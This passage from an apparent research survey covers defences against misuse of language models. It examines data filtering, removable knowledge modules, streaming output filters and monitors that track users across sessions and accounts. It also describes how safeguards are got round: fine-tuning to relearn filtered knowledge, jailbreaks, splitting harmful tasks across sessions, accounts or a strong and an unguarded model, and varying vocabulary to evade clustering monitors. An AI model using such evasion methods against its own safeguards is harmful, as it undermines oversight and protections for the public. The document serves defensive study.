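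The token filter slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no effect that the researchers could detect on other sciences or the humanities. To compare token filtering with document filtering, they trained models with 521 million weights at many filter settings. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering, the finer method, preserved more of the biology knowledge that the developer wanted to keep.

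Judging by the classifiers' scores alone, one would have expected the opposite result. The document classifier had an F1 score of 0.94, and the token classifier had 0.89. F1 combines how much of the target a classifier finds with how often its flags are right. The two scores were measured against different labels, so they are not strictly comparable. Even so, classifying a whole document accurately is of limited use if half of it is worth keeping.

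When Rathi and Radford deliberately added a few more errors to the labels, the filter became much less effective. They could make up for a weak classifier by lowering its threshold so that it removed more text, but the model then did worse in every area and needed more training to recover.

Filtering also affected how well the models learned to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse consumer health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions at twice the rate of an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

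Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The drawback is that it can't easily tell the unfamiliar words from each other. Probes on the filtered models were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease, so a developer probably couldn't teach such a model to discuss one and refuse the other.

### Training against the removed text

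When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as an RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered model. The model trained with loss masking needed three times as many as the RMU model, and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many. By this measure, token removal was almost nine times as durable as document filtering.

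In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a smaller gap between the two kinds of filtering, and a method that outperforms both. They use some of the medical documents as negative examples instead of throwing them away. In ordinary training, each batch of text produces a gradient, a list of small corrections to the weights that would make the text easier to predict. After every 50 ordinary steps, DETER takes one step on medical text with the corrections reversed, so the model gets worse at predicting it. This also makes the model worse at other subjects, but the rest of the training repairs most of that damage.

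The table gives their results for models with about a billion weights. The two middle columns show how much the loss on exam questions rose compared with an unfiltered model. The last column shows how many tokens of medical papers the model needed to train on before it could predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | Rise in loss, medicine | Rise in loss, biology | Tokens to recover |
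|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| DETER, with document filtering | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

DETER lasted about 20 times as long as document filtering alone, while token filtering lasted only about twice as long. That twofold difference is much smaller than the ninefold gap in Rathi and Radford's experiment, although their models were larger and the filter settings differed. The two RMU results are harder to compare because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that had already gone through filtering.

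The biology column also qualifies the case for finer filters. Token filtering did more than twice as much damage as document filtering here, to both biology and medicine. Rathi and Radford found token filtering's advantage by comparing filters that did equal damage to medicine. A developer who switches from documents to tokens without adjusting how much the filter removes may lose more of the model's biology knowledge.

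Even DETER's 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the model's original training data. Recovery in this test means predicting medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does, which may involve learning their style as much as their facts. Glarou and Jaggi found that, at the end of a longer attack, the DETER model still scored lower on exam questions than the document-filtered model but was no longer more resistant than the token-filtered one.

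### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

All these filters depend on finding the dangerous text, and they miss some of it or remove too much. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier found 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Their method, selective gradient masking, is meant to make such errors matter less by letting the model learn the subject in a part of the network that the developer can delete.

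The developer sets aside a small part of each layer for the forbidden subject. In one of their models this was one of 32 attention heads, the components that relate tokens to each other, and 64 of 4,096 units in the part of the layer that processes each token separately. The training then treats text in three ways:

- When the text is clearly about the forbidden subject, the training cancels all corrections to the rest of the model, so only the reserved part learns from it.
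- When the text is clearly about something else, the reserved part is off, and the rest of the model learns to manage without it.
- When nobody is sure, the whole model learns as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method still works if some forbidden documents are left unlabelled. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise in the forbidden subject, it contributes most to the model's predictions on that subject and receives most of the training updates from text about it. Unlabelled forbidden text therefore mainly changes the part that the developer will delete.

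Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forbidden subject. They hid the labels of a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled text. With ordinary filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million. This percentage, called leakage, stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish had no label, and it shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

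They then trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia, with biology as the forbidden subject. They compared gradient masking with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, the model trained with gradient masking knew less biology than either filtered model. It also kept some of the chemistry and medicine that the strict filter removed. Gradient masking slowed learning, so reaching the same general knowledge took about 5–6% more computation.

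The RMU model needed 50 steps of fine-tuning, or 13 million biology tokens, to relearn biology to the level of an unfiltered model. The weakly filtered model needed 325 steps, while the strictly filtered model and the one with gradient masking each needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens. Gradient masking therefore took seven times as many steps to undo as RMU, but only slightly more than the weak filter. Some of that small lead may exist because the gradient-masked model was slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, the two relearned biology at about the same pace. The main advantage of gradient masking is that it tolerates bad labels and preserves more knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

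### Larger models, real dangers and vetted users

Most of these models are very small by 2026 standards. Glarou and Jaggi, Rathi and Radford, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that their methods impaired larger models more on the forbidden subject. This is encouraging, but the evidence on relearning is less consistent. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training data to recover, while in the protein models that share grew with size.

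Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a handful supplied in the prompt. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied a method related to selective gradient masking to models with 8 billion and 32 billion weights. But it added removable parts to models that had already finished their main training, and it aimed to remove unwanted behaviour rather than dangerous knowledge.

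Medicine, Korean and Wikipedia's biology articles are also easier to remove than knowledge about a real weapon would be, because they are large subjects with distinctive vocabularies. Biology made up almost 4% of the Wikipedia text, probably far more than the share of dangerous material in real training data. When a harmful technique consists mostly of ordinary laboratory work, filtering it out would probably remove far more of the knowledge meant to be kept than these experiments suggest.

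Researchers also simulated the attackers, by running fine-tuning programs with fixed budgets and suitable data and then checking the loss or the answers to exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks would probably extract more from their models. None of these experiments measured whether a person with a filtered model would make less progress in a laboratory than a person with an ordinary one.

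Filtering also removes knowledge that vetted users need. A trusted vaccine researcher, for example, needs much of the same virology, so the developer has to keep a second model for her. Rathi and Radford suggest that the developer could add the missing material at the end of the filtered model's training, which would take less compute than starting again. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a filtered model with access to a restricted database, since the model can use facts it reads. Selective gradient masking produces both versions in one training run, because the developer can save the model before deleting the reserved part.

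Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a second model in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained a model with 800 million weights that had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch each module on or off for each deployment. One training run produced five versions of the model, each of which performed about as well as a separate model trained on filtered data, at a fifth of the total training cost. With a module off, the model also resisted a short fine-tuning attack about as well as a model trained on filtered data. The method performed about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights.

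Switching modules off also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabeled, the model with its modules off still did as well on the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The filtered models did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Both figures are high, which suggests that poor labels considerably weaken even the better method.

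Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, and they expect the method to be hard to put into production. The method also controls access only while the developer holds the weights, because anyone who had the whole model could switch the modules on. The vaccine researcher with the virology module has the full capability, including whatever a poisoner would want from it, so the developer has to rely on vetting her or on a filter.

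## Laboratory tests of filters that read text as it is generated

A filter that works during generation has to judge an answer before the model has finished it. If a user asks how locks work, the answer might open with two harmless paragraphs about pins and springs, then go on to advise either a homeowner or a burglar. After reading only those two paragraphs, even a perfect filter could only estimate how likely the rest is to be harmful.

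The available training data makes the problem worse. Researchers have many finished answers labeled harmful or harmless as a whole, but few labeled to show where the harm begins. A detector trained only on finished answers has had no examples that break off after 20 tokens, so its score for such a fragment may mean very little.

Most of the studies below report F1 scores, calculated from precision (the share of flagged answers that really are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers that the filter flags):

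F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A filter with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 score of 72 out of 100. Macro F1 averages two F1 scores, one for identifying harmful answers and one for identifying harmless ones.

### Judging fragments as if they were whole answers

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured how poorly detectors trained on finished answers judge unfinished ones. They trained detectors of three sizes, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models, and ran each one after every new token, treating the text so far as a complete answer. The table's last column gives results for their own system, the Streaming Content Monitor, which they trained to judge partial text. All scores are macro F1.

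| Weights in the detector | Trained on finished answers, tested on finished answers | Same detector, tested on partial answers | Streaming Content Monitor, tested on partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The largest detector's score dropped the most, but it was already the weakest of the three on finished answers. The middle detector's ten-point drop is probably a better guide.

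False alarms were the main problem. The largest detector still flagged 98% of the harmful answers, but it also stopped 37% of the harmless ones, even though Li, Sheng and colleagues let it stop an answer only after ten tokens had each scored at least 0.9.

One possible reason is that the detector was reacting more to the subject of the request than to the content of the answer. In the data, harmful requests had produced 99% of the harmful answers, but also 37% of the harmless ones, because models often refuse such requests or answer them safely. A filter that flagged every answer to a harmful request, regardless of the answer's content, would have scored almost exactly the same as this detector.

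### The Streaming Content Monitor

To train a better detector, Li, Sheng and colleagues needed labels for individual parts of each answer, so they built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 requests paired with answers. Some answers came from the existing WildGuard collection, and others from a model without safety training. The researchers used a vote among three existing moderation tools to decide whether the new answers were harmful. A language model then labelled each sentence, and the researchers kept only answers whose sentence labels agreed with the overall label.

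Within each harmful sentence, a simple rule marks nouns, verbs, adjectives and other content words as harmful and leaves words such as "the" and "of" unmarked. The rule is crude, since it marks "water" as harmful in a sentence about dissolving a poison in water, but it worked better than three alternatives. The simplest alternative gives every token the label of the whole answer, so a harmless opening counts as harmful if the answer later becomes harmful. A monitor trained that way scored 95.4, against 97.9 with the word rule. The true gap could be wider, because the scores depend only on whether the filter flags an answer and don't penalize stopping a harmful answer too early.

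The monitor is a Qwen2.5 model with two scorers attached. The token scorer rates each token, given the request and the answer so far. The whole-answer scorer rates the finished answer, and the researchers remove it after training. Its purpose is to shape the network that both scorers share, so that the token scores reflect something about how answers tend to end. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

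loss = α × token error + (1 − α) × whole-answer error + β × inconsistency

The settings α and β control how much each term counts. The inconsistency term applies a rule of logic, that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token:

inconsistency = −ln(1 − *h* + *h* × *m*)

Here *h* is the score for the whole answer and *m* is the highest score of any token in it. If the whole answer scores 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2, the penalty is about 1.27. If one token scores 0.95, the penalty falls to about 0.05. Without this term, the largest monitor caught 92% of harmful answers instead of 97%. Without the whole-answer error, it caught 81%.

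The monitor stops an answer once *k* tokens, consecutive or not, have scored above the threshold. As *k* increased, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li, Sheng and colleagues suggest a low *k* for a children's product and a higher one for customer service, where false alarms annoy users. They used *k* = 4 for their main results.

The monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, and it caught over 80% of these answers within the first 30% of their tokens. How much a user has read by then depends on the answer's length, since 18% of a 2,000-token answer is 360 tokens.

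The precision figures also depend on the dataset, in which 44% of the answers are harmful. The largest monitor wrongly stopped 2.3% of the harmless answers. If only ten exchanges in a million were harmful, as imagined earlier, that error rate would produce nearly 23,000 false alarms per million exchanges.

The monitor did much worse on unfamiliar data. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, the largest version beat two older detectors but caught only 43% of the harmful examples, and fewer than half of its alarms were correct. A score above 97 on FineHarm is therefore weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in a product whose users ask different questions.

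### Finding where the harm begins

Alibaba's Qwen team replaced the word rule with a more elaborate procedure. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of safety classifiers. One of them, Qwen3Guard-Stream, labels each token as safe, unsafe or controversial. "Controversial" covers content that some policies allow and others forbid.

To make the training labels, the researchers cut each harmful answer after every token and had several language models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, that token became a candidate for the start of the harm. A larger model then judged the cut text alone, with instructions not to guess what came next. This second check was needed because some models write harmful continuations after almost any text. The researchers labeled the earliest token that both checks flagged, and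 every token after it, as harmful.

Qwen3Guard-Stream raises an alarm only when it flags two tokens in a row, so one odd score cannot end an answer. On English answers, the version with 8 billion weights had an average F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for a related model that reads the finished answer. So with suitable training, judging partial text lowers the score by a few points, much less than the drops that Li, Sheng and colleagues measured in detectors trained only on finished answers.

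Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the filter raises its alarm at the right moment. Human annotators marked the earliest harmful sentence in 813 answers, and the filter's first alarm fell within that sentence almost 86% of the time. The filter performed less well on the long, informal reasoning that some models write before answering, where it detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

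*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 91% of those answers the marked sentence is the first one. A filter that raised an alarm during the first sentence of every answer, harmful or not, would therefore have scored higher than 86%. The test includes few answers that begin harmlessly and become harmful later, which are the hardest for a streaming filter.

### Forecasting what comes next

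Kavumba and colleagues built a filter called StreamGuard that tries to predict harm before it appears. Its training target for any unfinished answer is the average harmfulness of the ways the answer might continue:

target = sum of the continuations' harm scores ÷ number of continuations

Four language models each wrote four continuations of a partial answer, and a version of Qwen3Guard scored all 16. If 12 were fully harmful and four harmless, the target would be 0.75. An answer that has just introduced the first step of building a bomb contains no instructions yet, but most continuations would supply them, so the target is high. An answer consisting only of the word "The" could continue in any way, so its target is low.

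The table compares the 8-billion-weight versions of the two filters, with Qwen3Guard-Stream on its stricter setting, which treats controversial text as unsafe.

| Measure | Qwen3Guard-Stream | StreamGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on six sets of answers | 80.4 | 81.9 |
| Harmful answers flagged by the end of the marked sentence | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Harmful answers flagged later | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful answers missed | 7.9% | 4.9% |
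| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | 4.6% | 4.5% |

StreamGuard missed fewer harmful answers without raising more false alarms. The last row comes from harmless answers that share a lot of vocabulary with dangerous ones, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic should be lower. The timing figures come from the same 813 answers, so they also mostly concern the first sentence.

A developer can make the forecasts more cautious. When Kavumba and colleagues set the target to the worst continuation instead of the average, the filter missed only 3.8% of harmful answers but wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless ones. The forecasts also depend on which models write the continuations. The filter flagged 85.9% of harmful answers on time with a single Qwen model and 93.8% with a single Llama model. A forecast based on some models' continuations may be wrong for the model that the filter protects.

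Kavumba and colleagues' targets are easier to reuse with other models because they are attached to pieces of text. Qwen3Guard's labels are attached to tokens, and different models divide text into tokens differently. Kavumba and colleagues reused their targets to train a filter with only a billion weights, based on Google's Gemma, which had an average F1 of 81.3 on the six sets of answers.

### Using the model's own activations

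Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard are separate language models that read the text again. In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead use a small attached network that reads the activations of the model it monitors, the same basic idea as Anthropic's probes. Kelp has 20 million weights, a tiny fraction of the monitored model's total, and adds about 0.4 milliseconds per token.

Kelp keeps a running memory of the evidence so far. At each token, it updates the memory roughly as follows:

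new memory = (1 − *z*) × old memory + *z* × new evidence

The network learns to set *z* between 0 and 1. A value near 1 lets strong signs of harm overwrite the old memory, and a value near 0 preserves it through ambiguous text.

Li, Wu and colleagues had no labels for individual tokens, so they trained Kelp on an assumption about how the harm score should change over an answer. The first ten tokens should score as harmless, and the scores of the last ten should match the label of the whole answer. In between, the score should change as little as possible and should not fall.

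On WildGuard requests, Kelp trained without the assumption had an F1 of 84.3 when it judged only the finished answer, but 50.9 when an alarm at any token could stop the answer. Kelp trained with the assumption scored 84.6 and 83.3. Both versions used the same network, so the gap in the second score came from the training alone. A developer who tested only finished answers would have seen almost no difference between the two versions.

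The researchers also argue that a filter should be tested on answers from the model it will protect. Their benchmark, StreamGuardBench, contains 268,000 labelled examples from ten models. Kelp usually performed slightly worse when they trained it on one model's answers and tested it on another's. The drop was larger when they trained it on answers from a Llama model and tested it on answers from a Qwen model.

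Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, object that Kelp's assumption of a fixed pattern imposes the same progression on answers that turn harmful at different points. Their detector starts with the label of the whole answer. After each pass through the training data, it shifts the labels towards the places where its own score rose. They report that it matches or beats earlier filters with about 16 million trainable weights. A detector that learns from its own scores could reinforce its own mistakes, though the whole-answer labels limit this.

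*NExT-Guard* (2026) needs no token labels or extra training. It uses existing tools called sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activations into many distinct features, and tracks the features associated with risk. The paper also criticises Qwen3Guard-Stream for reacting too strongly to the meanings of individual tokens, which would lead it to block harmless text about sensitive subjects.

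### A second check before blocking

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a filter that stops an answer about preventing overdoses at the word "overdose". In the paper's system, an alarm from the streaming filter triggers a slower check, in which a language model predicts how the answer will continue and reasons about the whole answer. The system blocks the answer only if the model also judges it unsafe.

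The system was tested on GPT-4o's answers to four collections of sensitive but harmless questions and to a set of harmful questions disguised with four known jailbreak methods.

| Filter | Harmless requests refused | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion weights | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion weights | 11.4% | 24.0% |
| FreoStream without the second check | 28.7% | 12.0% |
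| FreoStream | 7.2% | 12.5% |

The second check removed three-quarters of the over-refusals and let through only slightly more attacks. By contrast, the larger Qwen3Guard-Stream refused fewer harmless requests than the smaller one but missed more attacks. The model keeps writing while the second check runs, though, so more of a harmful answer may reach the user.

*PGuard* (November 2026) uses a similar arrangement for models that handle images as well as text. A classifier that needs little compute scores every token as part of the same computation that generates the answer, and only flagged content goes to a separate reasoning model. *SentGuard* holds each sentence in a small buffer and releases it only after checking it, so it never shows unchecked text.

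### Steering the answer or backing up

A developer can also try to change a harmful answer instead of ending it. Li, Wu and colleagues compared Kelp with two such methods. SafeDecoding changes how the model picks its tokens, and Model Surgery edits the weights to suppress unsafe behaviour. Without a defence, 16.5% of the model's answers were harmful. SafeDecoding reduced that to 14.4% and Model Surgery to 16.1%, while replacing the answers that Kelp flagged with a refusal reduced it to 2.0%. All the methods slightly lowered scores on a general test of helpfulness. SafeDecoding affected only the first token or two, so it could not correct an answer that turned harmful later.

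Deleting unsafe text and letting the model try again worked better. A method called CARE holds the latest 40 tokens in a buffer before showing them to the user. If the filter detects harm, the system discards the unsafe text, prompts the model to reflect on the problem and lets it try again, up to five times. Zhao and colleagues combined CARE with Qwen3Guard-Stream and tested it on a small Qwen model, mostly with jailbreak prompts. A large language model judged the answers, and the share it rated safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. It also rated the answers higher in quality. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens.

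About one answer in seven was still unsafe by that judge's standard. The system also never revises harmful text that the filter misses, because it backs up only when the filter flags something.

### Missing from the benchmarks

A second judge, the WildGuard classifier, rated 95.7% of answers with CARE as safe, ten points more than the first judge did. Before CARE was applied, the two had differed by 17 points. Disagreements like this affect most of the results above, because researchers usually get their labels from other classifiers. Kavumba and colleagues used Qwen3Guard to score continuations, and Wang and colleagues took token labels from Qwen3Guard-Stream. Li, Wu and colleagues used the language model Kimi-K2 to label most of their benchmark, but checked its labels against human judgments. If a labelling model overlooks some kind of harm, a filter trained on its labels will probably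 overlook it too, and a test with similar labels won't expose the problem.

Datasets also differ over what counts as harmful. On requests in one dataset, Zhao and colleagues' largest full-text classifier had an F1 of 91 when it counted controversial content as unsafe and 76 when it counted such content as safe. On another dataset, it scored 69 when it counted controversial content as unsafe and 81 when it counted it as safe. That choice changed the scores by 15 and 12 points, so a difference of one or two points between filters, such as StreamGuard's lead in average F1, is small by comparison.

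The benchmarks mostly cover harms that a general-purpose model can often recognise, such as violence, hate speech, sexual content and self-harm, and cover expert dual-use subjects much less. A dangerous laboratory protocol and a legitimate one may share nearly all their nouns and verbs, so FineHarm's word labels would distinguish them poorly. The difference might be one temperature or one choice of strain, and a general-purpose model that labels the data may miss its significance. These studies therefore cannot show whether a filter would let a pharmacist read about botulinum toxin and still stop an answer that explains how to produce it.

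The simulated attackers are also easier to stop than real ones. Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests with published jailbreak methods, but a determined attacker can see where an answer stops, change the wording and try again. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing, disguised text and manipulated context may get past Qwen3Guard. FineHarm and StreamGuardBench pair each request with a single answer, so they cannot test whether a filter catches a harmful request split into several smaller ones.

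## Experiments on harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests

In 2025, attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets around the world. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that a separate program divided the operation into small tasks that looked like routine defensive work. Anthropic later identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

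Glukhov and colleagues warned in 2023 that a filter that checks one exchange at a time can pass every part of a harmful task split into harmless-looking requests. Making the filter stricter helps little, because ordinary users ask for the same parts, sometimes in the same words.

A user can send the parts of a harmful task in a single prompt (sometimes as fragments that the model reassembles), over several turns of a conversation, from separate sessions or accounts, or to different models. Each method needs a different defence. A monitor that reads the whole conversation can catch a task spread over several turns, but to catch one spread over several accounts, the developer has to compare requests from accounts that appear unrelated. If the user sends some of the parts to another company's model, the developer never sees those parts.

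### One prompt, several turns or several sessions

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much the way a task's steps are delivered to a model affects its success. They divided two harmful tasks, making a phishing kit and assembling a simple incendiary device, into steps. They gave the same steps to nine models in three ways, with 20 runs for each combination of model, task and delivery method. A run succeeded if its results earned at least half the points on a checklist.

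With all the steps in one prompt, 18.7% of runs succeeded. Sending the steps one by one in the same conversation raised that to 26%, and giving each step to a fresh session raised it to 37.4%. Refusals also became less common among the failures, which suggests that the models were detecting the overall aim less often. The success rate did not rise meaningfully for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. The experiment used only two tasks and an arbitrary pass mark, so the doubling of the success rate is more informative than the percentages.

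### A strong model and an unguarded one

An attacker can also give each part of a task to the model best suited to it. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tried this with 300 requests for code containing a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model they used, had the skill but refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model with public weights, was usually willing but rarely produced code that worked. When Opus wrote a sound program and Llama then added the flaw, GPT-4 judged 43% of attempts successful, compared with 2% for Llama alone and none for Opus alone.

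When the researchers had Llama do both halves of the job, its success rate rose only to 3.3%, so splitting the task did little without the stronger model's skill. Opus had been asked only for secure code, so even a perfect filter on its output would have let its answers through.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same approach on 50 harder biology questions, chosen because weak models usually got them wrong and safety-trained models refused them. A weak model wrote harmless-looking questions for a strong one and combined the answers. GPT-5 answered correctly 1.3% of the time when asked directly and 18.7% under the best of four ordinary jailbreaks, but splitting raised the score to 50.6%. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice. Splitting had a smaller advantage against models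 that refused less often, and ordinary jailbreaks sometimes beat it.

Splitting made the results worse on questions that the strong model would answer anyway. The technique gets past refusals but doesn't make the model more capable.

### A task with five steps

Withholding may seem immune to splitting, but whether it is depends on where the difficulty of the task lies.

Imagine a harmful task with five steps, of which only the fourth needs a rare skill. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of completing each ordinary step, and a 60% chance of completing the rare one with the model's help but only 2% without it. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the steps are independent. The chance of completing the whole task is then:

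- with the model's help on step four: 0.95⁴ × 0.60 ≈ 49%
- with that skill missing from the model: 0.95⁴ × 0.02 ≈ 2%

Splitting the task doesn't help the attacker in the second case. If he divides step four into ten questions, he will get ten poor answers. A filter could do as well by blocking only step four, but it would have to detect every version of the question. That is difficult, and withholding doesn't require it.

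Now suppose none of the five steps requires rare knowledge, and the attacker has an 87% chance of completing each one with the model's help. His overall chance is again about 50%. If the developer removes the knowledge behind one step, the attacker finds most of it in a textbook, so his chance on that step falls only to 70%. He still succeeds overall about 40% of the time. The developer could remove the knowledge for the other four steps too, but many other users need it. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, Opus contributed competent programming, a skill no developer would remove from a general-purpose model.

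Even if a skill is rare, the attacker might take step four to another model, paste in a paper that explains it, or rely on the model to work it out from ordinary facts. None of the experiments in this section tested splitting against a model with knowledge removed. The closest evidence is the 3.3% result for Llama, which was never good enough at the task.

### Reading the whole conversation

If splitting a task works by hiding its context, an obvious remedy is to give the filter more context. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes a separate moderator model that looks for malicious intent across a conversation and warns the main model. The moderator reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 51.2%. Also in 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed lightweight monitors that reassess a conversation after each new request, and published a set of harmful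 tasks already divided into steps.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used those tasks to build 582 harmful conversations between a user and an AI agent, and 583 harmless ones. The harmful tasks had three to thirteen parts. The paper measured how many harmful conversations a monitor could flag while wrongly flagging no more than 10% of the harmless ones.

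They also checked whether each flag was timely, meaning that it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that completed the task. The table shows results for four monitors built on the same model, Google's Gemma 4. Each column shows the monitor's best result within the 10% limit.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag was timely |
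|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, on its own | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The user's apparent aim, from the whole conversation | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, with the whole conversation as context | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that another model selected from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly helps with detection. But the monitor that did best in the first column had the worst timing, nearly always because it flagged too early. This is a concern because many of the early flags fell on preparatory steps that a harmless user might also take, although stopping an attacker early does no harm in itself.

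The monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent refused. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations and changed the copies so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. On most of the models tested, monitors that were supposed to judge the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies. A developer looking for malicious users might want those alerts, but blocking the conversation achieves nothing once the agent has refused.

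A 10% false-positive rate is also far too high for a public product, about 200 times the share of live traffic that Anthropic's exchange classifier flagged. The benchmark does not show how much of the advantage would remain at a rate as low as that classifier's. One model also wrote all the agents' replies and simulated their tools, so real conversations may be harder to judge.

### Keeping a record of each user

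A user can escape a conversation-level monitor by starting a new conversation. The next step is to keep a record for each account.

In their 2025 paper, Brown and colleagues first tested a filter that saw one request at a time. They measured it by AUC, the chance that the filter scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. An off-the-shelf classifier had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks but 0.60 on split requests. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the AUC to 0.89 and 0.76, so split requests remained harder to detect.

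The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a classifier judge them together. This raised the small classifier's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the AUC of a model with 70 billion weights from 0.71 to 0.86. Keeping the most suspicious requests worked better than keeping the most recent, because an attacker can push old requests out of a short history by sending harmless ones. But as the attacker mixed in more harmless requests, the defender still had to accept many more false positives to catch the attacker.

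Isak and Dressman propose recording what the user has obtained instead of how suspicious the user seems. Experts list the components of each attack in advance. After every session, a language model reads the answers and marks which components they supplied, and the system adds these to the user's running list. It flags the user once the list includes a set fraction of any attack's components. Repeated requests for the same component add nothing to the list, so they can't displace earlier evidence.

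The researchers compared this system, also called Magnet, with two others on 336 simulated user histories. A detector that judged each session separately caught only 44.6% of attacks, though 96.2% of its alarms were correct. One that pooled the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions, and the running list added only a little. Magnet's advantage was clearer when the researchers flooded the history with 25 copies of one session's messages. It then caught 66% of attacks, compared with 43% for the pooled detector.

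Magnet can detect only attacks that an expert has already broken down, and it assumes that the attacker keeps using the same account. Isak and Dressman leave the case of attackers who use several accounts to future work.

### Comparing accounts

To catch an attacker who uses several accounts, Brown and colleagues built a monitor in 2026 that looks for related requests across all users. It gives each request a suspicion score, converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups the request with similar ones. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group contains enough moderately suspicious requests from other accounts, a language model reads the most suspicious requests in the group together and decides whether to refuse. Few requests reach that stage, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

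To test it, the researchers also built the attack. They gave a supervising model a set of hard cybersecurity exercises, none of which it could solve by itself. It divided them among stronger GPT-5.2 agents without showing any agent the full task. Together, the models solved between 37% and 40% of the exercises. A standard monitor, which reads one agent's transcript at a time, caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

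The researchers then mixed the attacks into ordinary traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attacks while wrongly refusing 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% with a similar rate of wrongful refusals. At 100 to one, with 1.47% of harmless conversations wrongly refused, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the standard one caught 55%.

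Real traffic would contain far more harmless conversations than the experiment did, and the advantage shrank as more of them were added. With a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would also wrongly refuse 14,700 of every million harmless conversations.

Six testers with full access to the monitor attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They found that changing file names or vocabulary could spread an attack across several clusters, and the researchers revised the system in response. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tended to reuse variations of the same prompt after switching accounts.

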